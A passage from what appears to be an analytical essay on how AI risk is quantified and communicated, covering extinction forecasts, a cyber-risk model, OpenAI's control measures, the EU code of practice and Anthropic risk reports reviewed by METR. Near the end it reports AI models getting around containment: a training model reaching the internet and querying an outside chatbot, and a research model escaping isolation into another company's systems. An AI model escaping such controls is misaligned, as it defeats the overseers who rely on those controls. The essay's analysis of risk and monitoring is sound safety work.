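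The defeaters are also much vaguer than the Metaculus questions. The panel gave 71 percent to one of them, "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring". It is hard to imagine an event that would settle this, and the word "may" arguably makes it true already. A newer model would forecast better, but success on questions with clear answers would still be weak evidence of its accuracy on questions without them.

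### What to show an executive

The person who decides whether to release a model may have little technical background. Barrett and colleagues recommend a diagram that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, scientific agreement and numerical confidence. A short text beside it would define terms such as "unacceptable risk", for example as more than a given chance of losing a given sum. They would write "a 10 percent chance of harm" instead of "a 90 percent chance of no harm", because people take more risks when they read the latter. They think developers should test such diagrams in randomised trials before relying on them.

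Separate ratings would have helped readers of the 1975 reactor study, whose summary put well-supported and poorly supported figures in the same table. But the numerical confidence in their sample diagram is low, and they expect that to be typical. They hope a low figure will prompt an executive to ask questions. It might the first time, but if every large safety case gets a low figure because of the rule used to calculate it, executives will soon learn to ignore the figure.

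### The chance of human extinction

The best-known risk figures for AI are probabilities that it will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on these figures because they are guesses, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". A car insurer can base a probability on records of similar drivers, and astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids using the physics of impacts and the frequency of small ones, but there is no comparable record or theory for extinction by AI.

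Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other, and gave these probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | Low estimate (25th percentile) | Median | High estimate (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25 percent | 3 percent | 12 percent |
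| Forecasting experts | close to zero | 0.38 percent | 1 percent |

Few of the forecasters changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read their explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it.

Like Graydon and Holloway, they say that people find numerical risk estimates more believable. They add an argument about legitimacy. If a government restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, it owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and it can't give one for a number nobody can explain. They don't object to companies using such forecasts in their own decisions.

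Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster on very small risks, because track records can't reveal whether somebody exaggerates them. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They calculate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts under one scoring rule, and a trillion under another, for it to be 95 percent certain that the first would score better.

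Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker than it looks, because the two forecasters in their example answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough to tell them apart. If all of the questions were about events with less than a 1 percent chance, about a thousand would be enough. Larger exaggerations would show up with fewer questions. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 percent chance and none of them happens, that person has probably been exaggerating. The arithmetic is the same as for a software test with no failures. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case when they doubt that skill at forecasting elections, or even rare accidents, would carry over to forecasting AI extinction.

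They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up, since a forecaster who says "zero" and is wrong can get an infinite penalty. But those rules reward forecasters for stating their average belief. Someone torn equally between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million should say about 1 in 200. The larger possibility dominates the average, as with argument error, and that isn't a bias. More plausibly, they suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to become AI researchers or join forecasting communities.

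The blogger Scott Alexander had made the case for such probabilities earlier the same year, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that a probability is a convenient way to say how likely someone thinks an event is, and doesn't have to convey how much they know. Someone might say "50 percent" about a coin they have tossed a thousand times, or about a question they don't understand at all. In his view, banning the number would only make them say the same thing less clearly.

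This is a good defence of stating the number, but it doesn't answer the complaint about authority, since a politician who hears "50 percent" can't tell which kind of number it is. The better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is in their own essay. They accept that governments have to set priorities, and observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. That low priority rests on a judgement that an invasion is very unlikely. A government that ignores the risk of human extinction from AI, or spends a fortune on preventing it, is also judging how likely it is.

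Some conclusions also hold across a wide range of estimates. The forecasting experts, who were the less worried group, gave a median of 0.38 percent by 2100, or about 1 in 20,000 per year. That is about five times the limit that Britain's nuclear regulator sets for a far smaller disaster, an accident at a new plant that would eventually kill 100 people. The risk exceeds that limit whether the right number is 0.38 percent or 3 percent. This won't persuade anyone who thinks the forecasters know nothing, and a quarter of the forecasting experts gave a figure close to zero.

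### From test scores to expected harm

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so analysts have more data for modelling their risk. In December 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which models nine kinds of attack. The analysts split each kind into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, then estimate how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.

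The analysts measure an AI system's capability by its scores on Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which is based on security flaws that companies have paid people to find. Human experts, and language models playing experts, estimate how an AI system with a given score would change each factor. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to get a range for the total harm.

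An invented example shows how the estimates combine. Suppose that criminals attack small companies, and that an attack succeeds only if all three of its steps do:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 50 percent | 60 percent |
| Chance of reaching the important files | 40 percent | 50 percent |
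| Chance of locking them before anyone notices | 25 percent | 30 percent |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Without AI, the three steps succeed together 5 percent of the time, and the expected harm is

100 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $50 million per year

With AI, they succeed 9 percent of the time:

120 × 15 × 0.09 × $1.2 million = about $194 million per year

No factor has risen by more than half, but expected harm has almost quadrupled. The method is attractive mainly because it gives a total that few people could have guessed from the separate changes.

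An obvious objection is that the total comes from multiplying numbers that are mostly guesses. If each of the six numbers in the right-hand column could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the total could typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If the errors are all in the same direction, it could be wrong by a factor of 11. This might well happen, because the experts all start from the same test scores. If competition problems are a poor guide to real attacks, every estimate based on them will be off in the same direction.

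How much evidence there is varies from step to step:

| Step | Validated? |
|---|---|
| Measuring the AI system's test score | Yes, as a measurement, since others can repeat the test |
| Estimating attacks and damage without AI | Partly, from records of past attacks, though many victims never report them |
| Converting the score into extra attackers, attacks, success and damage | No |
| Multiplying the factors | The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has shown that the list of factors is complete or that they vary independently |
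| The total | Not yet |

The conversion from score to harm is the crucial step and the only one with no validation. Unlike an extinction probability, though, the resulting estimate can be tested. Researchers could test part of the conversion by asking two groups of people to attempt realistic attacks, giving only one group the AI system, and comparing how often they succeed. The predicted total could also be checked against insurers' claims. If a risk model predicted that this kind of attack would quadruple and claims barely moved for two years, that would be evidence against the model.

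### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains how the company controls a model from training to public release. The company relies on training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, adds that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

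The figures in 日本時事新聞 are response times. For example, OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An engineer can check this with a stopwatch, but the timing starts only when somebody gives the order. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a badly configured service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops such jobs automatically when it detects internet access, which should remove much of that delay.

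OpenAI uses thresholds defined in words to decide which models need stronger protection. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For "Critical" capability, it must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. This means the model, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

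Testers can check the capability half of this rule fairly easily by giving the model a well-protected system and seeing whether it breaks in. They have no such test for whether risk has been "sufficiently minimized", because the phrase could describe a remaining risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

OpenAI seems aware of the gap. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

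### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each large-scale risk. These estimates may be quantitative, qualitative or somewhere in between. The code's examples include a one-word rating such as "moderate", a grid entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

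A developer could therefore comply by using the kind of grid that Cox showed can put two risks in the wrong order. The code also has signatories define risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and these tiers are similar to OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that the Act covers, and allows its Preparedness Framework to define catastrophic risk differently. Two documents from one company could thus use "catastrophic risk" to mean different things, as the CIA's photo analysts and Sherman Kent's office did with "probable".

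### Anthropic's ratings and METR's reviews

Anthropic publishes long reports that rate risk in words. In the first, a pilot in 2025, it called the risk of sabotage by two of its models "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and Anthropic shows it material that the public can't see.

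In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development as "very low". METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating. Outsiders can therefore check whether the evidence justifies a verbal rating. Such a check is useful, but it only tests the argument, and the risk might still have been very low.

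*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report, says that two of the four main ratings rose but none went above "low". The rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The blogger says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but METR gives the February rating as "very low", so the two accounts disagree about whether it changed.

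Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praises the August report for covering both the total risk from Anthropic's models and the risk they add to a world where other companies have similar ones. But Mowshowitz complains that the report concedes several objections without changing its conclusions. If the report gave a number, readers could at least see whether a concession had changed it.

The most productive argument about the August report was over how much AI was speeding up research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's threshold for AI speeding up its own research is met if progress is, or is likely to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. The public report said that AI was making research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026),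 in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding 2 overall was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

METR then made its own estimate, after more than eleven weeks of access to the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on a combined benchmark were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

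The interval is so wide that "not yet by a factor of 2" was false precision, even though it appeared in a sentence instead of a table. If the interval is roughly right, there is something like a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

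The public can't repeat METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where it had relied on redacted material. This is better than with Tesla's crash data, which nobody outside the company and the regulator had examined. But readers still have to trust METR, as they would if it had reviewed a rating given in words rather than a figure.

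### Whether "low" is easier to check than a number

If Anthropic had written "1 in 10,000 per year" instead of "very low", experience could not have confirmed the figure, because it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to support it with 95 percent confidence. Experience can't confirm "very low" either. The first catastrophe would cast doubt on both, but too late to be useful.

The number would still let readers combine risks, which the words don't. The August report gives four ratings of "low" or better, and a reader might want to know whether the four risks together are also low. If "low" means 1 in 1,000, the total is about 1 in 250. If it means 1 in 50, the total is nearly 8 percent, which few people would call low. Risk also accumulates over time. A developer that accepts a 1 percent risk in each of 20 successive reports has accepted an 18 percent risk in total, although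 each report was equally reassuring.

Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for leaving the number out, because journalists would probably quote "1 in 10,000" without the 186 pages of argument behind it. It could mostly avoid this problem by defining its ratings as wide ranges, as Kent did for intelligence estimates. "Low" might mean between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year. METR could then say whether it agreed with the range or only with the word "low", though the ratings would be no more accurate.

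Developers could also forecast whether smaller events will happen before the next report, such as a model getting around the controls on its internet access. After several reports, these forecasts would begin to show whether a developer's judgement about its own models is reliable. The first results could come quickly. According to 日本時事新聞, one of OpenAI's research models broke out of its isolation in July 2026 and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The training model reached the internet in September. If OpenAI had forecast at the start of July that a model would get around its controls at most once in six months, the forecast would have been wrong within three.
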